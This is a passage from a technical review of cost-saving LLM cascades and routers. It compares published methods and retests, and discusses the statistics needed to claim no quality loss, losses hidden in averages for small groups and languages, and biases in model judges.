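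Aggarwal and colleagues compared AutoMix with FrugalGPT and with the router Hybrid LLM on five datasets, with GPT-4 as the strong model. They measured how much quality each method gained per extra dollar, compared with mixing GPT-4 and the weaker model at random. A result of 0 means the same gain per dollar as random mixing, and 100 means twice that gain. The table shows the lowest and highest results across the five datasets.

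| Cheap model | GPT-4's assumed cost relative to it | FrugalGPT | Hybrid LLM | AutoMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 200 times | −16.7 to 20.3 | 0.4 to 67.1 | 12.4 to 156.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 100 times | −8.7 to 9.4 | −0.5 to 7.2 | 8.5 to 83.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60 times | 10.1 to 87.2 | 1.8 to 21.7 | 18.8 to 151.2 |

AutoMix beat random mixing in all fifteen combinations, while FrugalGPT did worse than random mixing in four. But the models differed very widely in price, and the researchers counted all the repeated checks on a query as a single cheap call, because most of the cost comes from reading the text. They found good gains on many datasets once GPT-4 cost at least ten times as much as the cheap model. Claude Fable 5.2 costs only four times as much as Sonnet 5.5, so a self-check by Sonnet could easily cost more than it saves. The method also has little to check an answer against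 when the query comes without a text, as with general factual questions.

A simpler option is to let the cheap model decide when to pass a query on. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differ widely and unpredictably in how confident they must be to act rather than escalate. The implicit thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini were 38 percentage points apart, and those of two sizes of Qwen3.5 were 25 points apart. Telling the model the costs of a mistake and of escalation, and giving it more time to reason, brought its decisions close to optimal. The tests covered only predictions with two possible outcomes.

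### Agreement among several cheap answers

Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, use agreement between models instead of a scorer. Several different cheap models answer the query, and if enough of them agree, the cascade returns the majority answer. Otherwise, the query goes to a group of larger models. The only setting is the required level of agreement, which can be chosen using a small set of sample queries.

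In the test with rented models, the first group had three small models that together cost $0.58 per million tokens. The second had three medium models that together cost $2.58, and the last step was Llama 3.1 405B at $5. If all the models use the same number of tokens, a query that stops at the first group costs 88% less than asking the largest model directly. A query that goes through all three steps costs $8.16 per million tokens, or 63% more.

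Kolawole and colleagues report an average price 2 to 25 times lower than that of FrugalGPT, AutoMix and another cascade, at similar accuracy. They found that FrugalGPT's scorer escalated too often on hard tasks, and that AutoMix's eight self-checks per answer greatly raised its cost. However, they describe several parallel calls to rented models as costing no more than one. Parallel calls take roughly as long as a single call, but each adds to the bill, so the largest of these savings may be overstated.

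Getting several answers from the cheap model is worthwhile only when they cost very little. If each costs a fiftieth as much as the strong model's answer, three add 6% to the cost of a query that is escalated. If each costs a fifth as much, three add 60%, and the cascade saves money only if it keeps the cheap model's answer on more than 60% of queries.

This method fails when models make the same mistake. If three cheap models all agree on 70% of queries and are wrong on a tenth of those, the cascade returns those wrong answers to 7% of all queries. A stricter threshold can't catch them because the models already agree completely. Models often agreed on a wrong answer in the Colombian law test described earlier. Repeated answers from a single model are even more likely to share a mistake. *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning*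 (2023) tries to reduce this problem by having the weak model reason in ordinary language on some attempts and in program code on others.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Most cascades need labelled queries to set their thresholds. Valkanas, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *C3PO*, avoid this by using the strongest model's answers as the standard. The procedure has four steps:

1. Every model in the cascade answers a sample of unlabelled questions five times, and the agreement among a model's answers becomes its confidence score.
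2. A program tries combinations of thresholds, with fewer than ten levels for each model.
3. On a second sample of questions, it discards every combination that exceeds the cost limit too often.
4. From the remaining combinations, it picks the one whose answers most often match the strongest model's.

The third step provides the guarantee. Suppose an organisation wants at most 5% of queries to cost more than a cent, and has 100 questions in the second sample. The program sorts their costs from lowest to highest and accepts a combination only if the 96th cost is a cent or less. If new queries resemble the sample, the chance that one costs more than a cent is at most 5%. The share of queries over the limit was higher than promised in only one of 300 test runs.

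On 16 reasoning datasets, a cascade of four Llama models typically came within two points of the largest one's accuracy for less than a fifth of its cost. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the cascade reached 62.5% accuracy at $0.0019 a question, compared with 57% at $0.0053 for the largest model. But in this comparison the largest model also answered every question five times, with the final answer chosen by vote. A customer who asks it only once already pays much less, so switching to the cascade would save much less.

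The guarantee covers cost but not accuracy. Valkanas and colleagues prove only a loose limit on how far the chosen thresholds can fall short of the best ones. In their example with 150 questions, the cascade could disagree with the strongest model on up to 32% more questions than necessary, though the real shortfall was much smaller. The cost limit can also make the cascade so conservative that it leaves part of the budget unspent. Because the method treats the strongest model as always right, it can't learn where a cheap model does better. *CURVE* also works without labels, but keeps adjusting its thresholds while the system is in use.

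Dou and colleagues instead offer a guarantee on accuracy, for questions with a fixed list of options. They have the cheap model answer each of a set of labelled questions 16 times, then find a vote share that the right option reaches at least, say, 95% of the time. For a new question, the cascade accepts the cheap model's answer if exactly one option reaches this share, and otherwise sends the question to the strong model. If the votes are 10, 4, 1 and 1 and the required share is 50%, only the first option qualifies, so the cascade accepts it. If the required share is 20%, the second option also qualifies, so the question goes to the strong model.

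With two models and a 2.5% error allowance for each, at most 5% of queries receive a wrong answer that passed the test. The guarantee doesn't cover queries on which the strong model's list also fails to shrink to one option. The cascade handles confident mistakes by escalating more queries. If the right option gets no votes on more than the allowed share of labelled questions, the required vote share falls to zero, every option qualifies and the cascade escalates everything. The guarantee then still holds, but the organisation saves nothing. Generating 16 answers is also expensive. If each cost a twentieth as much as an answer from the strong model, the 16 together would cost 80% as much as one strong answer.

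### Paying for the start of an answer

In all these cascades, the strong model writes a full answer to each escalated query. Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, request only the beginning of that answer. They limit the number of tokens the strong model may write, add its partial answer to the question as a hint, and let the cheap model write the full answer. A Llama model with 3 billion weights solved 77.5% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems without help. The first tenth of the strong model's answer raised this to 81.1%, the first half to 85.4% and the first nine tenths to 94.1%.

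The best-performing version starts as a cascade. The cheap model answers two or three times, and if enough answers agree, the system returns the one they agree on. If not, a trained predictor estimates how long a hint the cheap model needs. If the predicted hint is very long, the strong model writes the whole answer instead. To train the predictor, the researchers tried hints of nine different lengths on each question and recorded the shortest one that worked. About 80% of the GSM8K questions needed no hint.

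The table shows accuracy and total cost at each method's default settings. ABC is Kolawole and colleagues' agreement method, CNK12 contains Chinese school mathematics, and HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests.

| Test | Strong model alone | RouteLLM | FrugalGPT | ABC | Hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 98.0%, $0.104 | 88.1%, $0.064 | 79.6%, $0.039 | 94.3%, $0.051 | 89.1%, $0.036 |
| CNK12 | 84.4%, $0.559 | 82.6%, $0.533 | 75.6%, $0.440 | 80.7%, $0.469 | 76.0%, $0.373 |
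| HumanEval | 83.5%, $0.021 | 83.5%, $0.020 | 78.7%, $0.019 | 84.2%, $0.015 | 77.4%, $0.012 |
| MBPP | 74.0%, $0.025 | 58.2%, $0.013 | 60.6%, $0.015 | 75.3%, $0.019 | 69.8%, $0.014 |

Hints saved 33% to 65% compared with the strong model but lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 points. ABC saved 30% on HumanEval and 24% on MBPP while scoring slightly higher than the strong model. An organisation that can't accept lower accuracy would therefore prefer ABC on these programming tests. One that needs only 90% of the strong model's accuracy could save more with hints. When Dong and colleagues tuned every method to reach that target as cheaply as possible, hints were the cheapest on all four tests, costing 20% to 45% less than ABC.

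These savings depend on a cheap model that costs almost nothing to run a second time. The researchers ran theirs on their own graphics card, at less than a hundredth of the strong model's price per token. The method also suits strong models that start their visible answer immediately. If a model reasoned in hidden tokens first, the user would pay for those tokens, and a low token limit could end the response before any hint appeared.

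### Cascade or router?

A rejected cheap answer adds proportionally more to the cost of a query when the two models are closer in price. Trying Haiku 5.5 before Fable 5.2 adds just over 1% to the cost of an ordinary escalated query, excluding the cost of the check. Trying Sonnet 5.5 first adds 25%.

Results are mixed on whether cascades or routers work better. In an earlier version of the study above, Bouchard found that a simple router beat the best cascade on four of five datasets, and attributed this to the cost of paying for the cheap model's answer first. But AutoMix beat the router Hybrid LLM in all fifteen of its comparisons, and in Dong and colleagues' test ABC was cheaper and more accurate than RouteLLM on GSM8K and HumanEval. The strong models in these last two studies cost 60 to 200 times as much as the cheap ones, so a wasted cheap answer added little to the total cost. Price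 gaps probably explain part of the difference in results, though the models, tasks and checks differed too.

A cascade is also slower. Even on an easy query, the first words appear later, because the system can't display an answer that it may still reject. At 20 milliseconds per token, a 300-token answer takes six seconds to write. A router could show the first words almost at once, but a cascade has to finish the answer and check it first. Agreement checks can multiply the delay. In Dong and colleagues' setup, one cheap answer took 0.38 seconds and three took 1.16 seconds, while their predictor took 0.007 seconds to choose a hint. A cascade therefore suits overnight document processing better than live chat.

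### When a program can check the answer

The advantage of cascades is clearest on tasks whose answers are hard to produce but easy to check. The main example is a programming task that comes with tests. Running the tests usually costs far less than another model call, and a program that crashes will fail them however confident the model was. Dekoninck and colleagues' experiment on real software problems, described in the theory section, showed how much a perfect check of this kind can help.

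A reliable check also lets the cheap model try again. Suppose it solves a task on 40% of attempts, each attempt costs 1 unit and the strong model costs 20. With one attempt before escalation, the average cost is 1 + 0.6 × 20 = 13, a saving of 35% compared with using the strong model for everything. With up to three independent attempts, the cheap model solves 78% of tasks and the average cost falls to about 6.3, a saving of 69%. The saving is smaller if the model keeps making the same mistake, but the check still catches the failures, and those tasks go to the strong model.

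Tests may be a less reliable check on a cheap model's program outside benchmarks. A benchmark counts any program that passes its tests as correct, but a company's tests may cover only a few cases, so a wrong program can pass them all. If the same model writes both the program and the tests, both may contain the same misreading of the task, and the tests will then fail to catch it.

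## Retests: routing methods compared on the same data

Most of the figures in the last two sections come from researchers testing their own methods, each with different models, questions and prices. In a retest, researchers give many methods the same recorded answers to learn from and to choose among. They can then measure whether a router gets more answers right than the best single model, and how much money it saves while getting about as many right. A claim that a router "beats GPT-5" can mean either. Retests have found only small gains in accuracy and often larger savings, though the savings vary widely between tests.

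### Small gains in accuracy

Li and colleagues used their pool of 20 small models to retest five routers designed for accuracy. Each router learned from 70% of the questions and chose models for the other 30%. The table gives averages over five random splits.

| Chooser | What it had to train | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | nothing | 48.8% |
| RouterDC | 7 billion weights | 61.3% |
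| Best single model (Qwen3-8B) | nothing | 68.0% |
| GraphRouter | 0.1 million weights | 70.3% |
| EmbedLLM | 12 million weights | 71.2% |
| MODEL-SAT | 14 billion weights | 71.9% |
| Avengers | nothing (it sorts questions into 64 clusters) | 71.9% |
| Best model for each test | nothing | 73.1% |
| Oracle | nothing | 91.6% |

The best router gained 3.9 points over Qwen3-8B, about a sixth of what the oracle gained. MODEL-SAT did no better than simple clustering, although it trains more weights than any model in the pool has. RouterDC did worse than using Qwen3-8B for every query.

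None of the five routers matched a simple method that chooses a model based only on which test a question came from. That method has an unfair advantage, because it relies on the models' results on the same test questions. Even so, the comparison suggests that the routers learned little beyond broad differences between subjects.

*The Routing Plateau*, published in June 2026, tests more methods, 21 in all, on five benchmarks with six encoders, the models that turn a query into an embedding. The researchers tuned every method on the same validation questions. On average, only 0.22 percentage points separated the top five methods on a benchmark, and statistical tests found no significant differences among them. A plain nearest-neighbour router averaged 76.95%, just behind the leader, a trained router called Zooter, at 77.01%.

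Some methods fell well short of this plateau. Hybrid LLM, designed for pairs of models, averaged 66.1%. Even the best combination of method and encoder on each benchmark scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

The plateau also appears when the score includes cost. On a benchmark with nine models, the researchers scored 16 methods by a weighted difference between accuracy and cost. At each of four weights, the top five were again almost tied. A company that already has a reasonable router would therefore gain little by replacing it with a more elaborate one that uses the same information.

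### What the routers learn

The researchers think this happens because routers learn which models are good overall but much less about which model will fail on a particular query. A router can learn to send mathematics questions to the model that is usually better at them, but the questions that model gets wrong may look just like the ones it gets right.

Several findings support this explanation. The routers chose each model about as often on hard queries as on all queries, and they strongly favored the model with the best overall record. But on the hard queries, correct answers were spread much more evenly across the pool.

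A query counted as hard if only a few models answered it correctly (at most three in a pool of nine). Hard queries made up 8% to 43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53% to 81% of the routers' shortfall from the oracle. This is partly by definition, because a router is unlikely to pick a wrong model when almost every model is right. A comparison with chance is more informative. On the hard queries in the nine-model benchmark, a random choice would be right at most a third of the time, and the nearest-neighbour router was right 34% of the time. Li and colleagues found a somewhat clearer advantage on questions that at most three of their 20 small models answered correctly. Avengers got 24.6% of these right, while a random choice would get at most 15%.

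Routers can also make different mistakes yet be about equally accurate. On one of the five benchmarks, some pairs of routers chose different models for up to 70% of the queries. In a typical pair, about 96 of every 1,000 disagreements affected whether the answer was right, with one router right in about 50 of them and the other in about 46. A developer who sees a new router fix dozens of an old router's mistakes should also count the mistakes it adds.

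The researchers then tested whether better training would help. They increased the number of training queries from about 23,000 to 302,000, tripled the size of the encoder and trained the encoder, which had been fixed until then. These changes raised the average accuracy of eight routers from 68.1% to 69.4%, a gain of 1.24 points. Nearly all of the gain came from combining more data with encoder training, and the larger encoder added only 0.05 points. The routers were still 13.3 points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router with the extra data and the larger encoder did equally well without encoder training.

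A shortage of training data is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap. This strengthens the case for giving routers evidence beyond the query, such as the beginning of an answer, although some untested method might still extract the necessary information from the query's text.

### How certain is a gain of two points?

When gains are this small, chance can easily produce or hide them. Shihab and colleagues examined this problem with eight small models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights, using 200 questions from GSM8K and 300 from each of three multiple-choice tests. The best router was a text encoder trained to predict how likely each model was to succeed.

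| Test | Best model | Best router | Router's gain | Oracle's gain | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 87.3% | 88.7% | 1.4 points | 9.7 points | 14.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 65.7% | 68.3% | 2.6 points | 28.0 points | 9.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 66.0% | 67.5% | 1.5 points | 20.0 points | 7.5% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 60.7% | 63.0% | 2.3 points | 30.7 points | 7.6% |

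The gain on GSM8K is three questions out of 200. The router's low shares of the oracle's gain are also partly due to lucky guesses, which inflate that gain on multiple-choice tests. But guessing rarely works on GSM8K, and the router recovered no larger share there.

Researchers usually report such results with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. The calculation assumes they decided what to measure before seeing the results. If they instead pick the model that scores best on the test questions and calculate an interval for that model, the interval is unreliable.

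Suppose eight models are each right 60% of the time, with independent errors, and each answers 300 questions. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so the highest of the eight will be about 64% on average. The ordinary interval around the highest score will miss the true 60% about 18% of the time, since

1 − 0.975⁸ ≈ 0.18.

This inflated score for the best model makes the oracle's gain look too small on average. Picking the best of several routers on the test questions makes routing look too good.

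Shihab and colleagues correct for this by giving every candidate a wider interval, so that all the intervals hold at once with 95% confidence. Their candidates were eleven policies: three trained routers and the eight options of always using one particular model. The smallest plausible gain from the best policy is then

highest lower limit of any policy − highest upper limit of any single model,

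or zero if this is negative, because always using the best model is one of the policies.

With this correction, the oracle's gain remained above zero on all four tests. On MMLU, for example, the interval widened from 25.5–36.2 points to 18.1–42.6. For the best policy's gain, the lower limit was zero on every test and the upper limits ranged from 12.2 to 20.9 points. The data are consistent with the best policy having no gain or a gain several times larger than the one measured.

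Wide intervals are unavoidable with 200 to 300 questions per test. The method widens them further by treating each accuracy separately, although every policy was tested on the same questions. A larger study could show whether a two-point gain is real. It would also need current models, because results from eight models this small are weak evidence about a pool of flagship models.

### Larger savings in cost

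A router can save money more easily than it can raise accuracy, because a cheaper model also correctly answers many of the queries that the best model gets right.

Li and colleagues tested this on their flagship pool. Hybrid LLM, FrugalGPT and RouteLLM chose between Qwen3-235B and GPT-5, while Avengers-Pro could use all 13 models. A higher α makes Avengers-Pro give more weight to accuracy. The last column of the table shows what a random mix of Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 would score at the same cost.

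| System | Average accuracy | Cost | Random mix at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.7% | $7 | – |
| GPT-5 | 66.0% | $126 | – |
| Hybrid LLM | 57.6% | $19 | 56.7% |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | $59 | 60.2% |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111 | 64.7% |
| Avengers-Pro, α = 0.35 | 60.4% | $14 | 56.4% |
| Avengers-Pro, α = 0.65 | 66.2% | $87 | 62.7% |
| Avengers-Pro, α = 0.95 | 68.6% | $124 | 65.8% |

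The largest saving while matching GPT-5's accuracy was 31.7%, using Avengers-Pro with α close to 0.65. The largest accuracy gain over GPT-5 was 2.6 percentage points, or 4% of GPT-5's score, at almost the same cost. These results came from different settings, so a buyer can't get both at once. Accepting a 5.6-point drop in accuracy could have saved 89%.

About 70% of the 2.6-point gain comes from SWE-Bench, where GPT-5 scored 16.7% and the router used models that scored about twice as high. Avengers-Pro's lead over GPT-5 was smaller than the 4.4 points its inventors had reported.

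Hybrid LLM and FrugalGPT did not match GPT-5's accuracy. Either could have done so by sending every query to GPT-5, so this result partly reflects their thresholds. The comparison with random mixing is stronger evidence against them, because Hybrid LLM scored less than a point above the mix and FrugalGPT scored slightly below it.

RouteLLM appears to beat GPT-5 by 1.7 points at 11% lower cost, but the scores on Arena-Hard, the test of open-ended requests, look inconsistent. GraphRouter's cheapest setting cost almost the same as Qwen3-235B and scored nearly the same on the other nine tests, so it probably sent that model almost every query. Yet it scored 85.1% on Arena-Hard, where Qwen3-235B scored 74.2%. Li and colleagues may have calculated some routers' Arena-Hard scores differently from the single models' scores, though Avengers-Pro's results show no such jump. Without Arena-Hard, RouteLLM's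 lead over GPT-5 shrinks to 0.7 points.

There are other reasons to treat the 31.7% saving as a favorable case. Several of the benchmark's researchers also developed Avengers-Pro. They ran it at 101 settings and reported the cheapest one that matched GPT-5 on the test questions, while RouteLLM had a single setting. A buyer has to choose a setting beforehand and would want some margin for error. At α = 0.70, Avengers-Pro scored 0.8 points above GPT-5 and saved 24%.

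Avengers-Pro has also done less well in other researchers' tests. In *The Routing Plateau*, it was one of many methods with nearly the same accuracy. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) ran it on four benchmarks in *When LLM Routers Overpay*. On two, it did not match the strongest model at any budget. On the other two, it matched the strongest model while saving 1% and 9%.

Shihab and colleagues found savings with their small models too. Four cost-aware methods cost 62% to 78% as much as using the best model for each test, and were 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. With so few questions, such small accuracy differences don't mean much, but savings of 22% to 38% are worth having even if accuracy is really the same.

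Li and colleagues also tested the automatic router of OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many providers' models through one service. The router's average score was 24.7% lower than GPT-5's, but its average covers nine tests and GPT-5's covers ten, because the router had no score on the test of tool use. On the same nine tests, the router averaged 49.7% for $82 and GPT-5 averaged 65.6% for $107.

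OpenRouter's router used the company's own pool, which included GPT-5 but not Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B alone would have scored 57.6% on those nine tests for about $3. The result therefore reflects both the pool and the router's choice of model for each query. It applies to the service as of December 2025.

### Paying for the strong model unnecessarily

Routers can waste money by choosing an expensive model when a cheaper one would do. In the tests by Lai and colleagues, the user sets a maximum price per query, and the router picks the model with the highest predicted quality within that limit. As the limit rose on RouterBench, several routers ended up sending nearly every query to GPT-4, while the oracle used it for fewer than 20%.

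This overspending happens when differently priced models do equally well on a query and the router tends to favor the expensive one. Differently priced models did equally well on 94.7% of RouterBench queries, although these include queries that every model got wrong. Lai and colleagues checked which of two equally good models the routers scored higher. A router trained to predict each model's quality scored the more expensive model higher 97.6% of the time, and a nearest-neighbour router did so 78.8% of the time.

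They then split each model's score into its average over all queries and the part that varied by query. With only the averages, the two routers preferred the expensive model 98.6% and 94.8% of the time. With only the varying part, the preference disappeared (46.0% and 47.7%). Relying on how good a model is in general, which limits a router's accuracy, therefore also raises its costs. The routers overspent even on the queries they were trained on, so unfamiliar queries are not the main cause.

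The comparison with the oracle overstates how much of this spending is avoidable. Suppose a router estimates that the cheap model has an 85% chance of being right and GPT-4 a 90% chance. If the user has set a high price limit and asked for the best answer, GPT-4 is the correct choice, even though the cheap model would usually have been right too. The price limit does cause some of the waste, because once GPT-4 is affordable, the router selects it for even a tiny predicted advantage. Under the λ rule, the advantage would have to be large enough to justify the extra cost.

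As a remedy, Lai and colleagues propose EquiRouter, a router they train on pairs of models. For each query, it learns to rank the clearly better model higher, or the cheaper one if both did equally well. The table shows the cost of matching the strongest model with each router, as a share of that model's cost.

| Benchmark | EquiRouter | Best competing router | EquiRouter without the rule for ties |
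|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 89.1% | 97.5% | 89.3% |
| MMR-Bench (text and images) | 87.8% | 99.0% | 88.8% |
| MixInstruct | 95.2% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| RouterEval | 77.8% | 87.2% | 78.8% |

EquiRouter cut costs by 5% to 22% while matching the strongest model's quality, a larger saving than any competing method achieved. Costs for the last two benchmarks in the table are estimated from model size, so the savings there may not match those on a provider's bill.

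Removing the rule for ties raised EquiRouter's costs by only 0.2% to 1.5% of the strongest model's cost, so most of EquiRouter's advantage must come from other parts of its design, such as learning from direct comparisons between models. A router trained on quality scores minus a cost penalty never matched the strongest model on any of the four benchmarks.

EquiRouter's lead also needs confirmation from other researchers. *The Routing Plateau* tested an earlier version of EquiRouter, which was about as accurate as the other leading methods and slightly behind Zooter when cost was taken into account.

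The same experiments show that routing sometimes improves accuracy very little over a single model. On RouterBench, GPT-4 alone scored about 80.5%, and none of the competing routers scored above 80.6% at any budget.

### A company's test of its own routers

LiteLLM makes software that connects applications to models from many providers. Its *Auto Routing Benchmark* is unusual because it reports a poor result for one of the company's own products. LiteLLM tested two routers on 300 prompts with three of Google's Gemini models. The rule-based router scores a prompt's complexity from features such as code or words that signal reasoning. The semantic router compares a prompt's meaning with labelled examples.

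A model from another provider compared each answer with the flagship's. A tie counted as half a win, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality. Ninety of the prompts also had answers that a program could check. The shuffled control used each model as often as the fitted rule-based router did, but assigned the prompts at random.

| Strategy | Win rate against flagship | Cost | Correct out of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
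| Flagship for everything | 50.0% | $9.32 | 82 |
| Semantic router, 52% to flagship | 48.2% | $4.89 | 82 |
| Semantic router, 38% to flagship | 46.8% | $3.89 | 82 |
| Cheap model for everything | 43.7% | $0.25 | 81 |
| Rule-based router, fitted | 41.5% | $3.89 | 71 |
| Rule-based router, default | 39.8% | $2.05 | 76 |
| Shuffled control | 39.2% | $3.78 | 68 |

The fitted rule-based router beat its shuffled control by 2.3 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.8, so its choices may have been no better than random. It also scored below the cheap model, which cost about a sixteenth as much. Its rules were based on a reasonable but wrong assumption about which prompts are difficult. It sent 97% of chat prompts to the cheap model and 97% of code prompts to the middle one, but the cheap model was good enough on 90% of the checkable reasoning prompts and only 50% of the chat prompts.

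Much of the loss came from the middle model. It cost 14 times as much as the cheap one, mostly because of its reasoning tokens, and got only 63 of the 90 checkable answers right. No router could have made good use of it here, and testing each model alone before tuning a router would have shown this.

LiteLLM concludes that the semantic router adds value because it beat the shuffled control by 7.7 to 9.0 points. But the control used the poor middle model heavily, as the rule-based router did, while the semantic router's costs suggest it hardly used that model. A fairer control would mix only the flagship and the cheap model at random. At the semantic router's two costs, this mix would have win rates of about 46.9% and 46.2%. The semantic router did 1.3 and 0.6 points better, which is well within the margin of error. Most of its measured advantage could therefore come from leaving out the middle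 model.

The test is small, and the judging model gave conflicting verdicts on 32% of pairs when the order of the answers was reversed. LiteLLM counted those pairs as ties, which pushes every win rate towards 50% and may hide real differences.

### A public leaderboard

*RouterArena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard where anyone can enter a router, including companies that keep their methods secret. In one ranking, the open-source A3M Router was first with 76.4, ahead of Sqwish with 75.3 and Microsoft's Azure router with 71.9. GPT-5 alone scored 64.3, and RouteLLM scored 48.1.

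These scores combine accuracy and cost, so a router can rank above GPT-5 without being more accurate. In the same ranking, A3M cost about five cents per thousand queries and GPT-5 about ten dollars. The leaderboard also lists accuracy and cost separately, and a buyer should look at those before the overall rank.

RouterArena rejects any router that was trained or tuned, even in part, on its questions, which removes one way to inflate a score. But each entrant can use a different pool of models. The ranking is therefore useful to a buyer comparing finished services but is a poor test of routing methods, because an entrant can also rise by adding a cheaper or better model to its pool.

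## Tests of quality: what "no loss" means and what averages hide

Reports of routing savings usually add that quality did not suffer, but they mean different things by it. Four meanings are common:

- *Equal average accuracy* means that the routed system gets as many test queries right as the strong model, though not necessarily the same ones.
- *A fixed share of the strong model's score* is usually 95%, as in RouteLLM's announcement.
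- *No visible preference* means that people or model judges who compare the two systems' answers choose each about equally often.
- *No significant difference* means that a statistical test found no gap larger than chance could easily produce.

The second meaning is the loosest. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that if the strong model is right 99% of the time, 95% of its score is 94.05%, so errors rise from 1% to 5.95% of answers. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 100 points to both models' scores on MT Bench would raise Mixtral's share of GPT-4's score from 89% to 99% without changing any answers. Stating the loss in percentage points of accuracy avoids both problems.

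The third meaning depends on which errors the raters can detect. They may have no preference between two well-written answers because they can't tell that one contains a wrong dose.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

A test on a small number of queries will often find no significant difference even when routing lowers accuracy. Suppose a routed system is two percentage points less accurate than the strong model, and on about 10% of queries one is right and the other wrong. With 300 queries, a significance test at the 5% level would detect the loss only about one time in five.

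To support a claim of no loss, they have to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter and then show that the real one is smaller. For each query, they record +1 if only the routed system is right, −1 if only the strong model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average is the difference in accuracy. If the systems differ in correctness on 10% of queries and are equally accurate overall, the variance of these scores is 0.10. The number of queries needed to rule out a one-point loss is then

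(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.10 / 0.01² ≈ 6,200.

The 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% test, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing it when there is no true difference. Ruling out a half-point loss would take four times as many queries, about 25,000. These figures apply only if both systems answer the same queries. With separate sets and accuracies near 90%, each system would need about 11,000 queries to rule out a one-point loss.

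Many of the tests in earlier sections used a few hundred queries. With 300 queries, even equal scores would rule out only losses of more than three points.

A test needs fewer queries when the systems it compares rarely differ. Elbakoury and colleagues tested a cascade from GPT-6 Luna to GPT-6.1 Sol on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The cascade got 97.95% right at less than half the cost of Sol alone, which got 97.88% right. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.15 to +0.38 points, which is good evidence against even a quarter-point loss on such problems. It is weak evidence about harder work, where the two models would disagree more often.

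Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, use a rule that would also suit routing studies. In testing models for bias, they counted a bias as present only if the whole interval lay above a chosen margin, as absent only if the whole interval lay below it, and otherwise as "unclear". Of the eight decision models in the study, Solar Decide had the fewest proven biases, with three in twelve tests, but its verdicts were so erratic that seven of the other tests were unclear. Without the "unclear" category, those seven results would have been mistaken for evidence of fairness.

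### Losses that the average hides

Suppose a company has 900 easy queries and 100 hard ones.

| System | Easy queries right | Hard queries right | All queries right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 855 of 900 (95%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 93.5% |
| Routed system | 864 of 900 (96%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 93.4% |

The average score falls by a tenth of a point, which almost any test would count as no loss. But scores on the hard queries fall by ten points, and small gains on the many easy queries hide this drop in the average. Customers share the loss if they all send a few hard queries, but if one group sends all the hard queries, that group bears the whole loss.

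Elbakoury and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the strong model is always right and the cheap one is right 99% of the time, but fails only on one kind of question about drug interactions. Sending everything to the cheap model would meet a target of 99% of the strong model's quality, yet get all of those questions wrong.

Speakers of minority languages may be at particular risk, because routers learn mostly from majority-language queries. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, found a less predictable pattern. They tested three pairs of small open models on multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. Their cascade pooled the four languages and escalated the half of the queries on which the smaller model was least confident. The share escalated differed between languages by 3 to 30 percentage points, depending on the models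 and the test. English had the lowest share in five of nine settings, Bangla in three and Urdu in one. A company therefore has to measure each group, because it can't assume it knows which one is losing.

Hossen and colleagues then escalated half of the queries in each language separately. This removed the gap in access to the larger model and changed average accuracy by at most 0.7 points. English gained 1.35 points on average, and the other languages lost between 0.3 and 0.6. But equal access did not reliably make accuracy more equal. In one setting, accuracy in the worst-served language fell from 58.1% to 56.3%.

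A minimum quality standard protects a group more directly, and its cost can be modest when the group is small. In the example above, suppose the strong model is Claude Fable 5.2 and the cheap one is Sonnet 5.5, at 4.8 and 1.2 cents per ordinary query, and the router sends Fable 200 of the easy queries and 40 of the hard ones. The bill is $20.64, which is 57% less than the $48 it would cost to send every query to Fable. If the company sends all 100 hard queries to Fable, their accuracy returns to 80% and the average rises to 94.4%. The bill rises to $22.80, still a saving of 52.5%.

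This works only if the company can recognise the group in advance, for example by language, subject or customer. If "hard" means that the cheap model will fail, the company has to predict those failures, which routers do poorly. It also has to measure each group separately. Ruling out a one-point loss in each of ten groups takes about 62,000 queries under the earlier assumptions, and more if the systems disagree more often on hard queries. Even then, the average for a group can hide losses in a smaller group within it.

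### Model judges and their biases

Most organisations can't afford to pay people to grade that many answers, so they use language models as judges. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid, 6,200 verdicts would cost $45 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $2 with Claude Haiku 5.5. But if the judge is biased, more verdicts make the result more precise without correcting the bias.

Figures for how often judges agree with people can be misleading. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of answers that human experts had compared. The top-ranked judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the experts on 84.9% of pairs, but its Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.51. The gap was 34 to 41 points across all 21 judges. Part of it probably comes from ties, because the 84.9% leaves out pairs that the experts considered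 equal. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, that level of agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70. Judges that handle ties poorly are a problem here because a claim of equal quality depends on recognising ties.

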